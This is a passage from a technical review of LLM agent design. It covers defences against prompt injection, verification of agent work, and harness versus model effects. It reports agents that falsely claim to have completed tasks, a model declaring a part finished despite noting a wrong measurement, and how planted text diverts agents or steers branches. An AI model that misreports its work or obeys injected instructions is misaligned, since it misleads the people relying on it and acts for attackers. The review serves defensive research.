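The third condition is that the gate relies on accurate facts. Palumbo and colleagues' retail rules use order records, such as the original payment method. Some of their airline rules depend on what the customer said, such as the reason for cancelling a flight. A gate can apply such a rule correctly to a reason that the customer made up.

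### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

In a prompt injection, an agent reads an email, web page or other text that contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This can happen because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this risk to a problem that database programmers solved by setting the structure of a query before inserting what a user typed. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data.

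Developers have tried training models to ignore such instructions, or filtering the instructions out. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of twelve published defences, mostly of these kinds. In that test, attackers who adapted to each defence defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

A different approach is to choose the actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. A model writes a plan from the request alone, to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Code then carries out the plan. Instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both.

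Many plans need a model to process the untrusted text, for instance to find an address in a document. A second model with no access to tools can do this. Code stores its answer in a variable that the planning model can refer to but not read. CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), uses a similar design. Its planner writes a program, and an interpreter runs it and checks where each value came from before passing it to a tool.

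The plan may still be a poor one, but outsiders' text has no part in writing it.

Dongol used a proof checker to establish when a related defence works. He compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same gate but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. Sending the user's free hours to anyone who requests a meeting therefore doesn't make an assistant insecure if it is supposed to do that.

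He proved that an agent meets this standard if the gate permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. The model may act on an instruction at any point after reading it, so if the plan withdraws the email tool only after the agent reads an untrusted message, the agent could send private data before losing the tool.

The proof covers injected instructions that each cause a single tool call, and it assumes that the model's timing doesn't depend on the private data or on the gate's responses. It doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to run.

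Withdrawing a tool also blocks its planned uses, so an agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't do its job. Human approval is an alternative, but Dongol shows that the gate has to record the exact text the user approves to stop the agent from sending anything else. If the gate records only that the agent may send one message, the agent could send a different one.

### What the protection costs

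*AgentDojo* is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which researchers can plant instructions in the data the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's stated scope succeeded. CaMeL also used two to three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the trade-off for several defences with GPT-4o. All four versions below also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less likely to succeed.

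| Added defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules check the source and purpose of each action | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The rules on sources prevented most of the successful attacks but raised the failure rate on ordinary tasks from 16.3% to 37.5%. The strictest rule quadrupled the original rate and stopped few additional attacks. To choose the best version, a company would therefore need to know how often it faces attacks and how much one would cost.

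Fixed plans do much worse when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of the 97 *AgentDojo* tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all do. The data in these tasks also contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a notice at a checkout to log in first. These are the results for GPT-4o:

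| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack succeeded against it. DRIFT also starts with a plan but can approve departures from it, which probably explains why it completed more tasks. Progent controls access to tools and updates its rules during the run, but it often blocked tools that the agent needed later.

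Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, so the zero result doesn't show how well CaMeL would perform on ordinary work. The four models are also fairly old, and a newer planner might anticipate more of the possible branches.

The security figures are also limited, because researchers have mostly measured them with fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using one attack adapted to Progent. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a more skilful attack might succeed more often. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under standard attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%.

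### When a refusal counts as a failure

Some of the measured drop in task completion depends on what happens after the gate blocks an action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that defences of this kind have lowered task completion on *AgentDojo* by up to 30%. They object that these comparisons treat a blocked action as the end of the task, although in practice the agent could ask a person to approve it. The comparisons also give the undefended agent credit for actions that many companies would never let it take without approval.

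They therefore counted the tasks that agents completed without human help. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks. FIDES, which requires approval only when an action breaks its rules on untrusted data, completed 50.1%. Prudentia, their own version of FIDES, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them, and completed 59.1%.

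By this measure, the gate lets the agent do more work alone. The comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise require approval for everything, but not for one that would let the agent act freely.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one approval can replace ten. But any instruction the user overlooked in the email would then count as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people review requests correctly, but they acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking.

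Hiding untrusted text doesn't have to reduce task completion when the agent doesn't need that text. In another test, agents had to post a comment or vote for a post on a website where other users' posts contained planted instructions. The instructions diverted undefended agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia hid the posts from the planner, and no attack succeeded. It completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent in all eight combinations of model and site, without asking for any approvals.

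### Agents that work through a screen

An agent that clicks and types in ordinary applications normally needs to look at the screen before each action. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that treating the whole screen as untrusted makes the agent useless, but trusting it makes the agent unsafe.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the whole program before the system observed the screen. The programs had to handle pop-ups, failed clicks and pages that were already open, so they averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On *OSWorld*, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

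*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) fixes much less in advance. The system hides the parts of the screen that outsiders wrote, and a model then writes a short program for the next action only. The program can query a separate model about the hidden text, but it must specify beforehand how the answer may be used. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a product description, the review supplies the words to type but can't change which field they go into.

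On 400 website tasks with three models, this system completed 53.6%, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent and 13.2% for Foerster and colleagues' design. The older design's lower score may be partly due to its planner, because it used GPT-5 throughout while the other two used newer models. The new system took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Choudhary and colleagues measured success only without attacks. They base their argument for security on the design and on hand-written rules that mark which parts of a page are untrusted.

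The model in this system still chooses each step. Code limits only how untrusted text can influence that choice, so this protection doesn't require a fixed order of steps.

### False data on a permitted path

Even when the plan is fixed, the data can be false. In the schedule example, a planted calendar entry can change the email's content but not who receives it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give another example, in which an agent collects this month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can't make the agent send other documents, but it can still pass as an invoice.

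False data can also affect which branch the code takes. Foerster and colleagues' plans contain conditions, such as whether a certain notice is on the screen, and a model looks at the screen to check them. If a page misleads that model, the code takes a branch that the plan allows but the user wouldn't want, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Choudhary and colleagues found a similar weakness in how the design locates buttons. In four of five runs, misleading content made the agent click the wrong button, although the plan and the branch it took were unchanged.

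A gate on actions also can't stop harm that consists only of words. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a planted document that leads to a misleading summary. In Palumbo and colleagues' test, the benchmark counted some attacks as successful even though the gate had blocked them. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded under the rules on sources, all through the agent's final reply to the user, which the gate didn't check.

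## Errors that remain when code controls the steps

A gate can block a payment, but it can't make a summary correct. Suppose code makes every control decision correctly and the model still has to produce $m$ pieces of content. If piece $i$ is right with probability $q_i$ when all the earlier ones are right, and the task needs every piece, then

$$P(\text{success}) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_m.$$

Errors within the steps limit what better control can achieve. In the earlier example, each of the eight summaries was right 90% of the time, so 57% of runs failed even with perfect control. Lowering that failure rate requires making the steps more accurate or catching their mistakes.

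*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment in which the model made no control decisions. A program gave it a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. That corresponds to an average accuracy below about 95.5% per turn.

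Accuracy also fell as the runs went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. When the researchers replaced the history with an error-free one, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher. Code could help by passing on only correct results, if it could recognise them. The models in this test answered without reasoning first, and earlier mistakes did not make models that did reason less accurate.

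Voting can also raise accuracy above that of a single reply, but only on some steps. Meyerson and colleagues assume that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose a model misreads a contract clause in the same way six times out of ten. By their formula, voting until one answer leads by three would then pick the right reading only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reply.

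### Five planted faults

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could still reach the right answer when a fault was planted in an otherwise orderly run. The model worked through a chain of sums in which each stage used the previous result. The researchers planted one of five faults in the prompt, basing them on failure modes from the Berkeley study, and then repeated the test with the same calculation presented as a loan approval. Each figure below is the share of 30 runs that still reached the right final answer.

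| Planted fault | Sums | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Other agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

Automatic retries didn't help with the last three faults. The faults remained in the prompt, so each retry produced the same error and only delayed its detection. In longer chains of up to seven stages, the faults corrupted every later stage.

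When Chen and colleagues gave the agent the true result of the previous stage to compare with and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered in 67% of runs with a fault other than a failed tool. Without the true result, it recovered in 8% of those runs, no better than the ordinary versions. In real work, the agent usually doesn't have the true result, because that is what it is trying to find.

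The task is very narrow. One agent did arithmetic, and when the tool failed it did the sum by hand, which wouldn't work if the tool were a customer database. The zeros also result partly from the test's design, because a stage that starts from a corrupted number will normally produce another wrong number. "Never" is slightly too strong, since with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, the agent recovered from 10% of the conflicting results. With Opus, it recovered from ambiguous instructions less often than with Sonnet. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about other work, but the reason retries failed, that repeating a step doesn't remove a false input, should apply more widely.

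### When the written branches run out

Code can also fail in situations its programmer didn't foresee. Chen and colleagues wrote ten requests with clear descriptions but missing or misleading labels. A program that relied on keywords and labels sent all ten to the wrong place, while Sonnet sent all ten to the right one. A simple program that compared the words of each description with sample descriptions also got all ten right, so the errors could be fixed without a model by having the code use the descriptions. The researchers chose the requests to defeat the first program, so its score of zero doesn't show how often such requests occur.

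Combinations of faults are harder to list in advance than single faults. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 256 possible combinations. The fixed workflow in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* failed silently in three scenarios, where it had a fallback for each single fault but not for several at once. In two of them, it refunded a customer but never sent a message, because both email and text messaging were down. In the third, it booked a trip but never sent the confirmation.

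The paper's router needs a list of alternative tools instead of a rule for every combination of failures. It stores the tools as a graph with a weight on each connection and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight. A refund normally goes through the customer database, the payment company Stripe and email, for a total weight of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, the program sets the weights of their connections to infinity, searches again and finds a path through Razorpay, another payment company, and text messaging, with a total weight of 6.

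If no path remains, the router calls a model to choose a lesser goal, such as booking only the flight when hotels and cars are unavailable. The router handled all 19 scenarios correctly with nine model calls. Six came when a required service had no working alternative, and three when a check had flagged a risk, such as a $15,000 refund. A ReAct agent also handled every scenario correctly but needed 123 calls.

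This is a sensible division of labour, but the test covered only the choice of path. The tools were simulated and never returned false data, the health checks were always right, and a fixed script stood in for the model. The nine calls therefore show how often judgement was needed, but not how well a model would have judged. In the scenarios about moderating online posts, the router used two tools each time, compared with five or six for the ReAct agent. Because the tools were simulated, the test couldn't show whether using fewer of them would have led to worse decisions about the posts.

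The fixed workflow may also have needed a smaller change than a new router. According to the paper, a final check would have to list the combinations of faults it covers. But a check that tests only whether the customer has received a message doesn't depend on which tools failed. It would have caught all three silent failures, though it couldn't have sent the messages.

It also helps to check whether an action took effect before retrying it. A payment can go through even though the reply times out, and a program that simply retries will then pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a wrapper that makes this check before retrying, and reports that it improved reliability with the model unchanged.

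### A verifier that knows the answer

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) included the false data that the router's test left out. Its orchestrator classifies each fault and picks a matching repair, such as fetching fresh documents when the old ones are out of date. On 100 synthetic tasks with visible faults, such as timeouts and malformed replies, the orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries.

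In a separate test, some correct tool results were replaced with wrong but plausible ones. The replacements triggered no error messages, and all of them would have satisfied a schema (a rule specifying which fields a reply must contain and their types).

| Version | Success | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Simple retries | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| ReAct-style loop | 86.8% | 13.2% |
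| Full replanning | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| New orchestrator without its verifier | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| New orchestrator with its verifier | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Without the verifier, the new orchestrator had the most silent failures because it had no signal to classify. The researchers planted false results at rates averaging 15%, so the systems without a verifier seem to have passed on nearly all of them.

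But the verifier checked answers against the benchmark's own success criteria, so it should have caught every wrong one. The zero shows that the orchestrator can act on a correct verdict, but it doesn't show that a correct verdict will be available. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say that the result holds only for their planted faults. With a live model choosing the tools, adding the verifier raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30.

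### Measurements, tests and specifications

Outside a benchmark, the most dependable check usually relies on information that the model didn't write. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write programs that generate 13 mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets. In one version, the model wrote its program in a single attempt. In the other, the harness built the part, returned its measurements and let the model revise the program. The model couldn't finish until it had seen measurements of its final version. The harness didn't reveal whether the part would pass, so the model had to compare the measurements with the specification on its own.

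| Outcome, out of 156 attempts | Single attempt | Measurements required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct part | 100 | 121 |
| Silent failure | 22 | 5 |
| Other failure | 34 | 30 |

The rule about finishing is a control decision in code, and it seems to matter more than the measurements alone. When the harness supplied the same measurements but let the model finish after an unmeasured change, the models again produced 100 correct parts, but with 14 silent failures instead of 5. That difference could still be chance, and the researchers ran two of the four models three months later for this comparison.

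A model may not act on a measurement it has seen. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. It noted that this was half the required length but still declared the part finished. Code that compared the two numbers would have rejected the part.

Code that checks an agent's work has to measure the right things. Rodrigues and colleagues' first grader accepted a plate with holes 5 mm deep in 8 mm of material, because it didn't check whether the holes went all the way through. When they tightened the grader and reran it on 519 stored attempts, 18 passes became failures.

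Software tests have the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stronger tests to *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real software issues. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Before that count, the developers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because those tests depended on details of the official repair.

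A formal specification covers more than tests because it states mathematically what the code must do for every permitted input. If a bug cuts off the edges of a plot, for example, the specification can require the frame to enclose all the points and touch the outermost ones. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote such specifications for the same 500 issues. They found that about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test were wrong for some input.

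Giving the model a correct specification to verify its code against raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%, cutting failures by two-thirds without changing the model. But the agents that wrote these specifications had seen the official repair, so the specifications gave the model knowledge as well as a check, like the blueprints in the Source Code Agent. When the model wrote its own specification, it resolved no more issues than it did without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

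### A model judging a model

When nobody can write a test, developers often ask another model whether the work is good. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 patches that had passed their original tests, though 55 of the patches were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, and they could run their own tests. Opus at high effort did best, but it still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, compared with 67% at low effort. More effort helped but didn't make the model a reliable check.

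For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer who saw only the issue could reasonably have accepted those 32.

A judge that reads only the agent's account can also accept a confident claim of success when the task failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service runs from *τ²-Bench* and found that in nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports 78% for airline tasks, but it counts every failure that left the database wrong without raising an error.

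Advani tested whether five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell the false successes from the real ones. He scored each model by how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing gives 50%. None exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification, because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 83%. If it flagged a tenth of all runs for review, it would catch 72% of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

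Looking up the refund in the database would show whether the agent had issued it, but not whether the customer was entitled to it, which depends on a separate rule.

The strongest evidence for model judges comes from Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which checks agents that use websites. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. On two sets of runs labelled by people, it accepted 1% and 8% of the failed runs, and it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. An older judge accepted 45% and 60%. Giving the older judge the same model as the Universal Verifier reduced this to 10% and 28%, so the design mattered as well as the model.

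The price is that it rejected about a third of the successes. Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, and a judge makes mistakes at the rates measured in these studies:

| Judge | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude code reviewers, all nine settings | 731 | 117 | 69 | 83 |
| Universal Verifier, Microsoft's own runs | 544 | 2 | 256 | 198 |
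| Universal Verifier, externally labelled runs | 552 | 16 | 248 | 184 |

The judges worked on different tasks, so the table doesn't rank them. At the error rates shown, the code reviewers would let more than half of the wrong results through. The Universal Verifier would stop nearly all of them but would also send back about 250 good ones.

### A better checker, a better model or a person

A better checker helps most when the model can do the work but sometimes reports a bad result. For example, a measurement can expose the half-drilled bushing, and a database lookup can expose the missing refund. Catching the error also allows a retry, which fixes the failure if the model gets the step right on another attempt.

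If every attempt fails the check, the task needs a better model or a different method. In the version with required measurements, DeepSeek V3.2 produced a correct part in 54% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them. Both used the same harness, so the check alone couldn't make up for DeepSeek's lack of skill. A better model is also the more likely fix for the false premises that Zhao and colleagues found in coding agents, at least where no program can test the premise.

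Other errors come from the request. One specification called for a bracket with a 60 by 40 mm base and a wall 8 mm thick, but didn't make clear whether the wall stood inside that area. The grader expected a total depth of 40 mm, and the mechanical engineer who audited it expected 48. A better checker or model can't find out which depth the customer wants without asking. Similarly, a model can suggest what to offer when every payment service is down, but someone at the company has to decide which offers are acceptable.

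People also have to deal with the checker's mistakes. At the error rates from Microsoft's own runs, the Universal Verifier would reject 454 of the 1,000 results above, including 256 correct ones.

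## Whether better models make orchestration matter less

Some control code becomes unnecessary when the model improves. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks early as it neared its context limit, which they called "context anxiety". They added code that cleared the context window so the agent could continue. When they ran the same harness with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior had disappeared, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight".

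In this case, training removed a control-flow failure that code had been preventing. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) generalizes from this case, arguing that every harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, so developers should retest those assumptions with each new model and delete the code that no longer helps. This is a form of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument in a 2019 essay of that name that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

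Qi and colleagues take the opposite view, that a stronger model's lower error rate doesn't guarantee that it won't fail. Both can be right, because Anthropic is concerned with how often the failures happen and Qi and colleagues with whether they can happen at all. They disagree only about ordinary work that can tolerate an occasional failure. For that work, orchestration is worth keeping only if it still prevents a noticeable share of failures with current models.

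The story of the resets is weak evidence on that point. Anthropic gives no failure rates for either model and doesn't say how much the leftover code held Opus 4.5 back. Later models also continued to stop early. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work. In 17% of the failures they could classify, the agent stopped early or didn't produce everything the task required. Language models did the classifying, and the category doesn't separate agents that forgot part of the job from agents that couldn't do it.

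A more capable model may make some control decisions worse. Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, concludes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted and often drifts beyond the task. This is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement. It is relevant here because going beyond the task is partly a failure to stop at the right point, which is a control decision.

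### A new model or a new harness

Three studies from 2026 compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the harness.

Sun and colleagues used 152 tasks based on projects that professionals had completed in fields from finance to manufacturing. They ran 14 models (12 according to the paper's text) in one harness, OpenClaw, and ran two of them in several harnesses each. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks.

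Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested agents on longer work. They turned the histories of real Python projects into chains of 20 coding requests. The agent handles each request in a new conversation and builds on the code it left from earlier requests. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. They compared four models in four harnesses on 58 of these chains.

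The table shows the gap between the best and worst success rates, in percentage points.

| Study | Different models, same harness | Different harnesses, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 16.8 | 4.9 and 7.2 |
| Vats and Golev | 4 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Cuadron and Gupta | 16 to 28 | 14 to 29 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. But the 14 models they tested include some weak ones, while they describe the harnesses as well engineered. The five best models in OpenClaw differ by only 7.0 points, which is close to the gaps between harnesses.

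For someone using Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the choice between switching harnesses and upgrading the model is fairly even. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in another harness, Cursor. Within Claude Code, upgrading to Opus 4.8 raised the pass rate to 15.8%, and upgrading to Claude Fable 5 raised it to 22.0%.

The choice of harness affected scores in Cuadron and Gupta's tests. As they emphasise, no alternative raised any model's score above its result in mini-swe-agent, the small open-source harness they started with, but the alternatives often did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 chains in mini-swe-agent and 15 in Codex CLI. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four models, completed 39 and 31. With one attempt per chain, some of these differences could be chance. Seven of the 12 confidence intervals include zero, and the other five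 show a loss.

The models also differ in how much they depend on the harness, as MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The results of Sun and colleagues allow a comparison between two successive OpenAI models in the same three harnesses:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% |

The gap between harnesses was 13.3 points (about 20 tasks) for GPT-5.4 and 2.9 points (about four tasks) for the newer GPT-5.5, as the bitter lesson would predict. ALE-Claw is a stripped-down version of OpenClaw that Sun and colleagues wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the missing features, while GPT-5.5 seems to have done no worse.

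Two models are too few to establish a trend, though. Sun and colleagues also rewrote OpenClaw's loop in another programming language, and the features they removed, such as scheduled prompts and plug-ins, mostly serve long-term personal use. It isn't clear why GPT-5.4 would need them for a single task. Claude Opus 4.7's score also differed by 7.2 points across harnesses, even though the resets had already become unnecessary for the earlier Opus 4.5.

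### Little of this is orchestration

None of the three comparisons tests moving the main control decisions from the model to code. The mainstream harnesses that Sun and colleagues describe all share the model-led loop and differ mainly in their prompts, tools and handling of long histories. A 4.9-point gap between such harnesses is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if code chose the steps.

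Vats and Golev provide the clearest example of differences in orchestration. OpenHands stopped every run after 40 turns and had its own retries and checking steps. OpenCode had no limit on turns and ran until the model finished or 15 minutes had passed. Each solved 50% of the tasks with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 46% with MiniMax M2.5.

OpenHands and OpenCode nevertheless failed in quite different ways. Twelve OpenHands runs failed by reaching the turn limit and 14 by accepting a wrong solution. OpenCode had no failures of either kind, but 31 of its runs failed through poor reasoning and 15 ran out of time. An engineer who read only the OpenHands failures might blame its stopping rule, yet OpenCode solved the same number of tasks without that rule. With 50 tasks per model, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of several points.

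Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, the third harness, but the size of that gap is doubtful. By their figures, Goose used only about 700 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is hardly possible if it resent the instructions and history each time. They mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, and the Goose count probably leaves out most of the repeated text.

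In Cuadron and Gupta's comparison, four chains stalled for more than two hours in one command because one of the harnesses, pi, has no time limit on a single command. A better model might avoid starting a command that never ends, but a time limit is simple to write and works even if the model fails to detect the problem.

### Strong models still benefit from an outside verdict

Cuadron and Gupta then changed how the run was controlled. In the ordinary version, the agent submitted its work, got no feedback and moved on to the next request. In the new version, a program ran the hidden tests after each request except the last. If they failed, the program sent the agent back once with a message that verification had failed. The agent didn't learn which test it had failed or why.

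All ten models completed more chains with this rule, though the gain ranged from 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22.1 for GLM-5.3, and three of the gains could be chance. These are the results for the weakest and strongest models in the study, which Anthropic released four months apart:

| Model | Chains completed without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 38.2% | 44.6% |
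| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 66.8% | 73.9% |

The better model made a difference of 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for the rule. But the rule was at least as useful to the better model as to the weaker one. It removed about 10% of Opus 4.8's failures and 21% of Opus 5.5's, because a stronger model is more likely to find and fix a mistake once alerted that there is one.

In a related test with three models, restarting the agent for another round on the same faulty code without the message didn't help. Adding information to the message helped more than adding rounds. When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failed requests in one round. With the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% after four.

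The models could not reliably judge for themselves whether finished code was correct. Seven of the ten accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5, which was the best at writing the code, was among the lenient reviewers.

The rule combined a control decision in code with a fact from outside the model, and the experiment doesn't justify a fixed order of steps. Most users won't have a full set of hidden tests, but Cuadron and Gupta suggest that someone can often try the new feature and report that it doesn't work. A few mistakes by that person would do little harm. In a version with two models and one continuous conversation, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points, though rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

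The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test, because each repair began in a new conversation and the agent had to relearn how its own code worked.

### How a test set-up added 30 points

On *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness had a much larger effect on the score of a very recent model. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so it isn't a simple success rate. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

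ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups for the previous version of the model. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts a long conversation instead of relying on those notes. These are some of the scores for GPT-6 Astra:

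| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard set-up, the score depended heavily on how long the model reasoned before each move. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning, reasoning longer made almost no difference to the score.

OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

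In both set-ups, the model chooses every move. The adapted set-up changes the model's memory, so the 30 points come from the harness but not from orchestration as defined here. Better memory can still prevent wrong control decisions. An agent that remembers that a door is locked won't keep returning to it, even without code that forbids the move.

The gap did not steadily shrink as the models improved. It was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, 36 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on a separate set, and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score with the adapted set-up, so its successors can only narrow the gap, by scoring higher without the extra memory.

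Anthropic saw a similar pattern with compaction on *BrowseComp*, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. This harness feature became useful only when the model was good enough to use it. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% in the same set-up. Sonnet 4.5 was apparently bad at choosing what to keep in a summary.

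Code that contains knowledge of a particular task is more likely to become less useful as models improve. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Sutton's argument is about this kind of built-in knowledge, and it applies less well to a general feature such as memory, which the model can use in any game. Poor transfer to other tasks may not matter to a company that runs the same refund procedure every day.

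According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up by arguing that shared conditions keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but a developer choosing an agent needs to know how well the model performs with the memory it will have when deployed.

### When the model writes the control code

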